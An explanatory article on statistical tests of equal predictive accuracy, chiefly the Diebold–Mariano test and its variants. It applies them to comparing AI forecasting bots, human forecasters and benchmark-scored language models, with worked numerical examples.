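# Testing whether one AI system or forecaster is better than another

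## What does it mean for one forecaster to be better than another?

A test of equal predictive accuracy is a statistical method for judging whether one forecaster's lead over another reflects a real difference in accuracy or could easily be luck. Econometricians developed the best known of these methods, the Diebold–Mariano test, to compare economic forecasts. The same problem arises when people rank AI systems. Benchmarks rank AI models by the share of questions they answer correctly. Forecasting tournaments rank people, and lately AI programs, by scoring the probabilities they give to future events. Both rank entrants by their average scores, so there is a first place even if every entrant is equally good.

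Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast world events, ran a tournament for AI bots from January to April 2026. The 297 scored questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Of the 173 bots, GreeneiBot2 came first with an average of 18.90 points per question, and Preseen-Atlas came second with 18.25. The points measure how far a bot's forecast beat those of the other bots on the same question. A third bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged slightly more than Preseen-Atlas but finished fifth because it answered fewer questions and the organisers rank bots by total points.

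GreeneiBot2 won, but it is harder to establish that it is the better forecaster. A gap of 0.65 points could come from better judgement or from luck on a few events. Telling these apart requires knowing what a score measures and how much of it is due to luck.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so a tournament needs a rule for scoring probabilities against outcomes. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some tournaments double the squared gap and some authors flip the sign, so two published Brier scores may not be on the same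 scale.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible value is 0, and all others are negative. Our 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. If the forecast is 99% instead of 80% and the event does not happen, the Brier score worsens from 0.64 to 0.98, while the log score drops from −1.61 to −4.61. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls that his mathematics department at York switched its football prediction tournaments to log scores after 2014, and that players who put 100% on one outcome towards the end finished on minus infinity.

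Both scores are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, a tournament might score forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, with lower scores being better. Someone who believes 70% and says q would then have an expected score of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so they would do best by claiming certainty.

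### Randomness and error

Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the forecaster scores q². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

and adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) calls the p(1 − p) part "irreducible randomness". It depends only on the event, so it is the same for every forecaster, even one who knew p. The rest, (q − p)², is the forecaster's own squared error, the only part that skill can reduce. For an event as uncertain as a coin toss, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, so being ten percentage points off adds very little to the part due to randomness.

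Subtracting one forecaster's expected score from another's on the same question cancels the p(1 − p) term and leaves (q_A − p)² − (q_B − p)². Nobody can compute either forecaster's error because p is unknown, but over many questions the average score difference approaches the average difference between their squared errors. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) proved this in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* for a general family of scores that includes Brier and log, and their proof allows forecasters to learn from earlier outcomes. A forecaster's absolute accuracy is much harder to determine; Aldous and Bruss (2020) call it "a deep question" in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*. Aldous also raises, but sets aside, the philosophical worry about whether a one-off event has a true probability at all.

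The log score splits in a similar way, but its error term weights mistakes differently. If one forecaster says 46% when the true probability is 50%, and another says 1% when it is 5%, both errors add the same expected penalty under the Brier score, 0.0016, but the second adds about thirteen times as much as the first under the log score. Two forecasters can therefore rank differently under different scores, so one is better than the other only by a particular score.

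### Luck, and how much of it contestants share

An expected score is an average over all the ways events could turn out, but a tournament produces only one of them, so the observed score is the expected score plus chance variation. Aldous considers a 100-question tournament in which every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and averages exactly 0.25. A rival who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected average of 0.26, but still beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Aldous also simulated 100-question tournaments with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with a typical error of 15 points in 78% of them. These contests had only two forecasters, and in a large field the winner is often not among the most skilled.

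Contestants who answer the same questions share much of their luck. Suppose A gives an event a 20% chance and B gives it 25%. They score 0.64 and 0.5625 if it happens, and 0.04 and 0.0625 if it does not. The outcome changes each score by at least 0.5, but it changes the difference between them by only 0.10. Aldous warns that chance variations are so highly correlated between contestants that a valid significance test is "quite complicated". Taking the score difference on each question removes this complication, because a surprise that hurts both forecasters equally cancels. It does not remove correlation between questions.

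### A result and a claim about skill

Anyone with the data can check, without a statistical test, that GreeneiBot2 scored better than Preseen-Atlas on these questions, and the organisers need nothing more to pay out the prize money. The same data support only to a degree the claim that GreeneiBot2 is more skilled, meaning that it would score better on further questions of this kind. Another batch of questions, or a few events going the other way, would have produced different averages. A test is needed to judge how far the data support the claim about skill.

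A claim about "questions of this kind" assumes a larger set of questions to which the claim applies. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks, Miller (2024) treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and treats skill as the average score over that population. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, similarly separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

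A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so even its benchmark accuracy is uncertain. A test is therefore needed to claim that A would get more right than B in another run on the same questions, though not to report that A got more right in this run. Similarly, in forecasting, Lai and colleagues keep the questions fixed and treat only the outcomes as random, so their method estimates which forecaster was closer to the true probabilities on the questions asked. Extending the result to other questions requires a further assumption.

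The assumption that questions are randomly sampled holds only loosely in real tournaments. Nobody picked the questions about Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's filing at random. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) observe in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that assumptions of random sampling are often simple to write down but difficult to satisfy or verify. The relevant population is something like the questions that Metaculus might have asked in early 2026. A reader who wants to know which bot to trust on elections in 2028 is interested in a different population, and no calculation on the 297 questions can show whether the result carries over to it.

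### The vocabulary of testing

In the same tournament, Metaculus also compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", on 99 of the questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question.

The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the two teams have equal predictive accuracy, meaning that the expected difference between their scores is zero.

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and the true average. If the questions are independent, it equals the spread of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. In the contest between Pros and bots, the standard error is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the gap between them. For the Brier score, MacKay gives an upper limit that also assumes independent questions. If two forecasters'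 probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of their average score difference over 100 questions is at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01. He suggests trusting a lead only when it exceeds about two standard errors, or 0.02 in this example. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. The runner-up had copied bookmakers' odds.

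A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. If all the method's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. The interval for the bots against the Pros was −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero, a lead of more than four points for the Pros, and a lead of two points for the bots.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. The p-value for the Pros' lead was 0.247, so if the teams were evenly matched, the Pros would lead by at least this much about one time in four. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

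Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers often plan for 80%. Greenland and colleagues point out that two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, will both reach significance only 64% of the time. About a third of the time, only one will, and the studies will appear to conflict. Two tournaments can likewise give conflicting results for the same pair of forecasters by chance alone.

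*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors in interpreting these quantities in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. One common error is to take a large p-value as proof of equality. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that when the Pros and the bots met again in the summer of 2026, the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The data are compatible with equality, but also with a modest lead for either side, and the p-value does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. The same caution applies to the headline of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).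 The leading AI system's p-value against the superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier tournaments) was 0.41, which fails to rule out parity but does not establish it.

Another error is to conclude from overlapping intervals that a difference is not statistically significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the difference between the averages has a p-value of 0.03. The comparison should use the uncertainty of the difference, which can be roughly estimated for GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas from their intervals of 15.18 to 22.61 and 13.52 to 22.99. The standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two bots' scores were unrelated, and about 1.1 if they had a correlation of 0.9. The gap between the bots was only 0.65 points, so these figures give no good reason to think GreeneiBot2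 is the better forecaster, though it may be.

### Right answers and probabilities

Benchmarks and tournaments look like different problems, because a benchmark answer is usually right or wrong while a forecast is a probability. The score difference on each question puts them in the same form. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, so that lower is better in both cases:

| Question | A's score | B's score | Score difference (A − B) |
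|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: A right, B wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Benchmark: both right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast: A says 80%, B says 60%, event happens | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Forecast: the same, event does not happen | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.28 |

Either kind of contest yields one number per question, and the average of those numbers is the gap on the leaderboard. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute zero. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question is usually more precise than treating their scores as independent. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance (the squared standard error) of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were independent.

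Miller illustrates the result with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points in its favour. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 questions, and the interval runs from 7.2 points in its favour to 1.0 in Galleon's. Although Dreadnought's lead is larger, chance could easily explain it, because the interval includes zero.

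## How does the Diebold–Mariano test decide whether two forecasters differ?

The Diebold–Mariano test uses only the score differences. An analyst averages them, estimates how far that average typically strays from its true value by chance, and divides the average by that estimate. The larger the ratio, the harder it is to attribute the gap to chance.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the test in 1995, after circulating a first version in 1991 as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*. Unlike earlier tests, it works with many different accuracy measures. It also allows forecast errors to be biased, non-normal, and correlated both over time and between the two forecasters.

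### Building the statistic

The analyst first chooses a loss, a measure of how bad each forecast turned out to be, such as the Brier score or the log score with its sign flipped. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, argue that the right loss depends on the decision the forecasts serve and note that rankings can change with the loss. The test's result holds only for the chosen loss.

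Number the questions from 1 to n in order of time, and write L_A,i and L_B,i for the losses of forecasters A and B on question i. The score difference is

d_i = L_A,i − L_B,i.

Lower losses are better, so a positive d_i means B did better on that question. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of d_i is zero. The evidence against it comes from the average difference, d̄ = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)/n.

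The next step is to find the standard error of d̄, which is harder when the differences are correlated. If B's good questions come in runs, a lucky run moves the average further than the same number of unrelated lucky questions would. The autocovariance at lag j measures how far differences j places apart move together:

γ_j = (1/n) × the sum of (d_i − d̄)(d_{i−j} − d̄) over i = j + 1, …, n.

At lag zero this is the ordinary variance, γ_0. Adding the later terms gives an estimate of the long-run variance, ω²:

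ω² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_{h−1}).

The factor of 2 appears because squaring a sum counts each pair of questions twice. The forecast horizon, h, is how many periods ahead the forecasts are made. Diebold and Mariano stopped at lag h − 1 because the errors of the best possible forecasts are correlated only up to that lag. Suppose someone forecasts inflation six months ahead, every month. An oil shock in June affects all six forecasts whose windows include June, so errors up to five months apart are correlated, but errors six months apart share no shocks. Tournament questions rarely form such a regular series, so the analyst has to judge which ones are correlated.

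The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n).

If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, DM approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

Diebold and Lopez warn that even weak correlation can matter a lot, because the autocovariances add up. If the correlation is 0.1 at each of the first five lags, the long-run variance is γ_0 × (1 + 2 × 0.5), twice the ordinary variance, so the standard error is 41% larger.

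In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) followed these steps closely to compare temperature forecasts implied by prices on Kalshi, a betting exchange, with public weather forecasts in seven American cities. He used the squared error in degrees as the loss, and subtracted the public forecast's loss from the market's for each city and day. Neighbouring cities often share their weather, so he averaged the differences across cities to get one number per date. He also allowed for correlation between dates in the standard error. At the end of the first hour of trading, the market's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was 2.44°F, against 2.70°F for the best public forecast. The difference was significant at the 1% level.

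### The small-sample correction

With few questions, the estimate of ω² is itself unreliable, and the original test declares too many differences significant. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two changes that have become standard. One is to multiply the statistic by a factor below 1:

DM* = DM × √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n].

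The other is to compare the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. With 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, the factor is 0.66 and the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.13. With 100 forecasts made one period ahead, the factor is 0.995 and the threshold is 1.98, so the correction hardly matters.

It does not prevent another problem with short series, a negative estimate of ω². The statistic then does not exist, because a negative number has no real square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts made six periods ahead and got negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but that makes the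 statistic infinite, so the analyst then always rejects equal accuracy. A common alternative gives distant lags less weight, which guarantees that the estimate is not negative. The Newey–West standard errors that Crosier used work this way.

### With independent questions, a paired t-test

If the questions are independent, every autocovariance beyond lag zero is zero in expectation, and the analyst can set h = 1. The long-run variance is then just γ_0, and the correction factor is √((n − 1)/n). That factor exactly offsets the fact that γ_0 divides by n where the usual sample variance, s², divides by n − 1. What remains is

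t = d̄ / (s/√n),

the paired t-test of introductory statistics courses.

Suppose A and B forecast the same 100 independent questions. A's average Brier score is 0.180 and B's is 0.165, so B leads by 0.015. The per-question differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standard error is 0.10/√100 = 0.010. This gives t = 0.015/0.010 = 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from −0.005 to 0.035, so B may be well ahead or slightly behind.

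A bootstrap can also produce a p-value. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, subtracts the average from every Brier difference so that the differences centre on zero, as the null hypothesis requires. It then draws 10,000 new samples from these centred differences and records each sample's average. The p-value is the share of those averages at least as far from zero as the observed average difference. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on questions from the betting site Polymarket, reports a bootstrap interval for the Brier difference between each pair of models on the questions both answered. With independent questions and a reasonably large sample, these methods should give nearly the same answer as the t-test.

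### Right-or-wrong answers and McNemar's test

On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, every score difference is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Model A alone is right on 15 of them, model B alone is right on 7, and on the other 78 both are right or both are wrong. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 22 questions on which the models disagree:

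z = (15 − 7)/√(15 + 7) = 1.71,

with a p-value of 0.09. The paired t-test on all 100 differences gives 1.72 and the same p-value. The two nearly coincide because the variance of the differences is almost the same as the share of questions on which the models disagree. The t-test subtracts the square of the average difference from that share (0.22 − 0.08²), whereas McNemar's test assumes that the average is zero, as the null hypothesis states.

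An exact version, called the sign test, needs no normal approximation. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and 22 tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 7 with probability 0.13. This p-value is higher than the approximate one because 22 disagreements can split only in whole numbers, while the normal curve is smooth. Diebold and Lopez recommend the sign test as a complement to their main test when samples are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more generally against normal approximations on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and in its simulations, the resulting intervals also fail in paired comparisons.

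### Why pairing helps so much

If an analyst ignores the fact that the two forecasters answered the same questions, the same lead of 0.015 looks much less significant. Each forecaster's Brier scores vary much more than the differences between them, because some events surprise everyone. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, each average has a standard error of 0.025, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.025² + 0.025²), or about 0.035. This gives t = 0.42 and a p-value of about 0.67.

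The two calculations differ by one term. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and the unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance. In the example, the two variances add up to 0.125, while the variance of the differences is only 0.01. This implies a correlation of 0.92 between the two forecasters' scores. Pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 12.5, so an unpaired comparison on 100 questions is only as precise as a paired comparison on eight.

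Pairing helps most when one forecaster is slightly but consistently better. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the outcome. The differences are small, but they all have the same sign and vary little, so their standard error is also small. Comparing the forecasters' separate averages would hide this advantage, because scores vary much more between easy and hard questions. Meteorologists have the same problem because some weather is harder to predict. For that reason, *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (2025) applies Diebold–Mariano tests to paired differences.

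The gain from pairing is usually smaller for language models answering benchmark questions. Two forecasters of the same event share its outcome, but two language models each generate their own answers with some randomness, and pairing cannot cancel randomness they do not share. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the gap needed for significance on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. For typical models that get about half the questions right, it is 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging each model's results over many answers to every question lowers the paired figure to between 2 and 4 points.

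The unpaired calculation is the right one when two models answered different random samples of questions. It is also often the only one available when developers publish averages and standard errors but not the score on each question. If two forecasters' scores on the same questions were negatively correlated, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one but still correct.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

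Two forecasters can differ significantly even when the separate confidence intervals around their scores overlap. Charts of benchmark results often show these intervals, and readers tend to treat overlap as a tie. In the example, A's interval runs from 0.131 to 0.229 and B's from 0.116 to 0.214, and the difference is not significant in the paired test either. But if the same averages and standard deviations came from 400 questions, the paired standard error would be 0.005, t would be 3, and the p-value would be about 0.003, which is strong evidence that B is better. The separate intervals would still overlap, at about 0.156 to 0.204 for A and 0.141 to 0.189 for B.

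Checking for overlap sets too high a bar for two reasons. It adds the two margins of error together, although independent errors partly cancel, and it ignores the correlation between the scores. With 100 questions and the standard deviations above, these are the gaps in Brier score that each method needs:

| Method | Smallest gap that counts as a difference |
|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals do not overlap | 0.098 |
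| Unpaired test at the 5% level | 0.069 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 0.020 |

The standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, so if the intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, provided the standard errors are right. If they do overlap, the reader has learned very little, because the difference may still be significant.

No redesign of the error bars fully solves this, because the uncertainty depends on which two models are compared. Wang gives the example of two models with nearly identical answers and a third that answers very differently. The gap between the first two has a small standard error, the gap between either of them and the third has a large one, and a single bar per model cannot represent both. But Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is close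 to the standard error of one model's own score, as a correlation of about 0.5 would produce. On such a benchmark, a reader can get a rough answer by checking whether one model's score falls inside the other's interval. The gap needed to fall outside that interval is much smaller than the gap needed for the two intervals not to overlap.

### What must be true of the differences

In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2025) trace the test's key assumptions to the 1995 paper and Diebold's 2015 retrospective. The score differences must have a stable mean and variance, and the correlation between any two must depend only on how far apart they are in time and fade as that gap grows. Averages of such differences then approach a normal distribution.

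These conditions apply to the differences, not to the forecasts, so both forecasters may be biased and their errors may be correlated over time. Diebold and Lopez point out that a shock that worsens several forecasts in a row may affect both forecasters equally and so leave no correlation in the differences. The test takes the forecasts as given and does not account for how any model behind them was estimated, so they can come from a survey or an unknown model.

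The mean is stable only if one forecaster's advantage stays the same over the whole period, which is often doubtful. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions for the US economy. The professionals outperformed simple statistical methods mainly in recessions and did about as well as them in calmer times. A test based on the average over the whole period often misses such an advantage. If A's lead in one half of the period cancels B's in the other, the average difference is zero and the test can't detect either lead.

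A changing advantage also distorts the standard error. The autocovariances measure each difference from a single overall average, so a slow drift looks like strong correlation between neighbouring questions and inflates the estimate of ω². Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, proved that in large samples the standard test then almost never rejects a true null hypothesis. The inflated standard error also makes real differences in average accuracy harder to detect. They propose measuring each difference from a local average that moves with the drift.

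Correlation that fades too slowly causes a different problem. Coroneo and Iacone show that as this correlation strengthens, the test first loses power and eventually starts to give false positives when forecasters are equally accurate.

### Heavy tails and the log score

The normal approximation also fails if a few questions dominate the average. For independent questions, Miller requires that there be many of them and that scores have finite variance. For correlated differences, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu assume slightly more, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails. Brier differences always meet the variance and tail conditions because they lie between −1 and 1, but log score differences can be arbitrarily large. Suppose A gives an event a 99.99% chance, B gives it 99%, and it does not happen. A's Brier score is worse than B's by only 0.02, but A's log score is worse by 4.6. Over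 100 questions, this one event moves the average Brier difference by 0.0002 and the average log difference by 0.046. If A had said 100%, the average log difference would be infinite and the test statistic could not be computed.

Even with finite scores, the approximation can fail badly in a small sample. Suppose A says 99% on each of 30 independent questions, B says 90%, and the true probability is always 96%. The two have almost exactly the same expected log score. A scores 0.095 more than B when an event happens and 2.3 less when it doesn't. There is a 29% chance that all 30 events happen, in which case A leads by the same amount on every question, the standard error is zero, and t is infinite. If just one event fails to happen, t drops to 0.19. The t-test estimates the risk of a large loss from the losses in the sample, which may well include no large ones. Capping forecasts at 1% and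 99% keeps the variance finite but wouldn't change this example, because both forecasts are already within those limits.

Diebold and Lopez describe two tests that are less sensitive to extreme values, though neither is a simple replacement. The sign test counts how often each forecaster does better, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the rank of each difference by size. The signed-rank test requires the differences to be symmetric around their median, and the differences here are far from symmetric. The sign test's null hypothesis is that each forecaster is equally likely to do better on a question, not that their expected scores are equal. These two hypotheses are equivalent for right-or-wrong answers but can differ greatly for log scores. Over 100 questions like those in the example, A would do better on about 96, so the sign test would reject its null hypothesis in A's favor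 even though the forecasters' expected log scores are practically equal.

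## Does the test judge the forecasts or the system that made them?

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that he and Mariano meant their test for comparing forecasts, not models, but researchers used it to compare models in much of the later literature. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in a comment on the article, point out that forecasts made by judgment rather than by a model are scarce, so the test would have had limited success if it had worked only for them.

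Economists usually compare models by simulating a forecasting contest. With data from 1960 to 2020, they might fit two models to the years up to 1990, forecast 1991, add the 1991 data, refit the models, forecast 1992, and so on. Diebold objects that comparing models on the full sample is simpler and more compelling. In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) agree that full-sample tests can be much more powerful, but add that simulated contests are less vulnerable to data mining and show how a model's performance changes over time.

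This disagreement arises because a model's forecasts depend on parameters estimated from limited data, and those estimates are partly luck. A good model with badly estimated parameters can lose to a worse one. Whether the test should count that against the better model depends on what the analyst wants to know.

### When one model contains the other

In 1996 the econometrician Kenneth West proposed testing the models themselves. His null hypothesis is that two models would be equally accurate if their parameters had the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data, called population values. Since the actual forecasts use estimates, the standard error generally has to allow for estimation noise. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, describe two cases in which the analyst can ignore that noise in large samples.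 In one, the analyst fits and scores the models with the same loss, such as squared error. In the other, the test period is very short compared with the estimation period.

The usual statistic still fails in both cases when one model contains the other. Suppose the outcome y is pure noise with variance 1. Model 1 always predicts zero. Model 2 predicts b̂x, where x is an indicator with variance 1 and b̂ is a coefficient estimated from 100 past observations. The true coefficient is zero, so at population values the two models are identical and West's null hypothesis is true. But b̂ has a variance of about 1/100, so Model 2's expected squared error is 1.01, compared with 1.00 for Model 1. The statistic therefore centres on a lead for Model 1 instead of on zero.

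Using more data to estimate b̂ shrinks the lead, but as b̂ approaches zero, the two forecasts converge and the average difference and its standard error both approach zero. Their ratio may then not follow a normal distribution. In 2001, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the ratio's distribution for nested models, where one model contains the other. The distribution depends on the number of extra predictors, the relative lengths of the test and estimation periods, and whether the estimation window moves or expands.

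Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offer a simpler repair. Write ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the two forecasts and e₁ and e₂ for their errors. Then

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)².

Under the null hypothesis e₁ is essentially unpredictable noise, so the first term averages about zero. The second term can never be positive, and it is the penalty that Model 2 pays for estimating a useless coefficient. Clark and West add it back, using

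f = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

in place of the ordinary score difference. In the example, the average squared gap between the forecasts is about 0.01, exactly the amount by which Model 2 was behind. The analyst then divides the average of f by its standard error and rejects equality at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because the only alternative of interest is that the extra predictor helps.

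The adjusted statistic is only approximately normal, but it worked far better than the raw one in simulations. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the smaller model was correct, using a test that should reject 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was 0.8% for the raw statistic and 8.0% for the adjusted one. The raw test was also worse at detecting real improvements. In one simulation of 360 forecasts, modelled on stock returns, it detected a useful predictor 3% of the time, compared with 19% after the adjustment.

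Their example compares two models on 80 quarterly forecasts of American GDP growth from 1985 to 2004. One used only past growth, and the other added an index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. When both models used a moving estimation window, the smaller one had a slightly lower mean squared error, 3.89 against 3.93. On the adjusted test, the larger model was significantly better, with a statistic of 2.07. The index contains information about future growth, but someone who had used the larger model in those twenty years would have forecast no better than with the smaller one.

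Applying this adjustment to unrelated forecasters would be a mistake. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, A says 50%, and B says 90%. B's expected Brier score is 0.41 against A's 0.25. The adjustment subtracts the squared gap between their forecasts, 0.16, from B's score and makes the two look equal.

Sometimes neither model contains the other, but they share predictors, and only the shared ones matter. Corradi and colleagues handle this case by adding a small amount of random noise to the numerator of the statistic and adjusting the denominator to account for it. The noise keeps the ratio well behaved when the forecasts are nearly identical. When the forecasts differ more, the noise matters less as the sample grows. Because the noise is random, two analysts with the same data can get slightly different p-values.

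### Testing the whole method

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the whole "forecasting method", which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of past data. They reject scoring a model at parameter values that nobody knows, because a forecaster's estimation errors will affect the forecasts. On their approach, a simple but wrong model can deservedly beat a correct one with too many parameters to estimate well.

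They also ask when each method does better. Their null hypothesis is that nothing known at the time of forecasting helps predict which method will have the lower loss. The analyst chooses some clues, such as the previous score difference or an indicator for recessions, and regresses the score differences on them. If the clues predict the differences, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and can use the same regression to choose the method with the lower predicted loss next time. A tournament organiser could use the topic of a question as a clue, to see whether one bot is better on elections and another on company results. The test can miss a real pattern if the analyst leaves out an important clue or includes many useless ones.

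Zhu and Timmermann's main objection is that this null hypothesis is almost impossible to satisfy. Under squared error, two different forecasts have the same expected loss only if the true expected value lies exactly halfway between them. If A says 60% and B says 70%, the true probability must be 65%, and it must fall at the midpoint on every other question too. There is no reason for a real process to follow the midpoint of two people's forecasts. Giacomini and White knew of this condition and built their simulations to meet it, generating each outcome as the midpoint of the two forecasts plus noise. Their test had accurate error rates in those simulations, but that is little evidence of how it performs on other data.

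The weaker hypothesis, that two methods are equally accurate on average, can be true, but the Giacomini–White standard error may then be wrong because it ignores correlation between successive one-step-ahead differences. Zhu and Timmermann simulated 100 forecasts with strongly skewed noise, where one method averaged the last three observations and the other always predicted zero. They set the true mean so that the two methods were equally accurate on average. A test at the 5% level rejected equality 26% of the time with the Giacomini–White standard error and 20% with Newey–West standard errors. Splitting the series into two halves and applying a t-test to the two averages reduced the rejection rate to 6%. With only two averages, however, t must exceed 12.7 to reach significance, so this test will miss many real differences.

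*Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) disputes the approach on another ground, with a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true but the statistic grows without limit as forecasts accumulate. This can happen when a model is fitted only once. Suppose the outcome has mean 0.2 and variance 1, the model always predicts the average of 25 early observations, and its rival always predicts zero. Averaged over all possible sets of 25 observations, the model's excess squared error is 1/25 = 0.04, the same as the rival's 0.2² = 0.04. But any particular fit is almost certainly better or worse than the rival. If the 25 observations average 0.3, the model's excess error is only 0.01, and it will keep outperforming the rival. If they average 0.5, the excess is 0.09, and it will keep losing. With enough forecasts, the test will detect this lasting difference between one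 fitted version and the rival, even though the two methods are equally accurate on average.

Testing one trained language model on thousands of questions can establish how good that model is, but the model is still only one result of its training method. To support a claim about the method, researchers need to test several models trained with it.

### A test for forecasters who keep their methods secret

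West's corrections require details that forecasters rarely publish, including the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation sample. Demetrescu and colleagues designed their 2026 test for evaluators who have only the forecasts and outcomes. The test is robust to estimation noise from an unknown source, and a variant also allows the volatility of the score differences to change over time.

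The analyst orders the score differences by time and averages them over a short window that moves forward one forecast at a time. The test statistic is the largest of these averages in absolute value, divided by a standard error. The largest of many averages will often be large by chance, so the threshold comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random draws.

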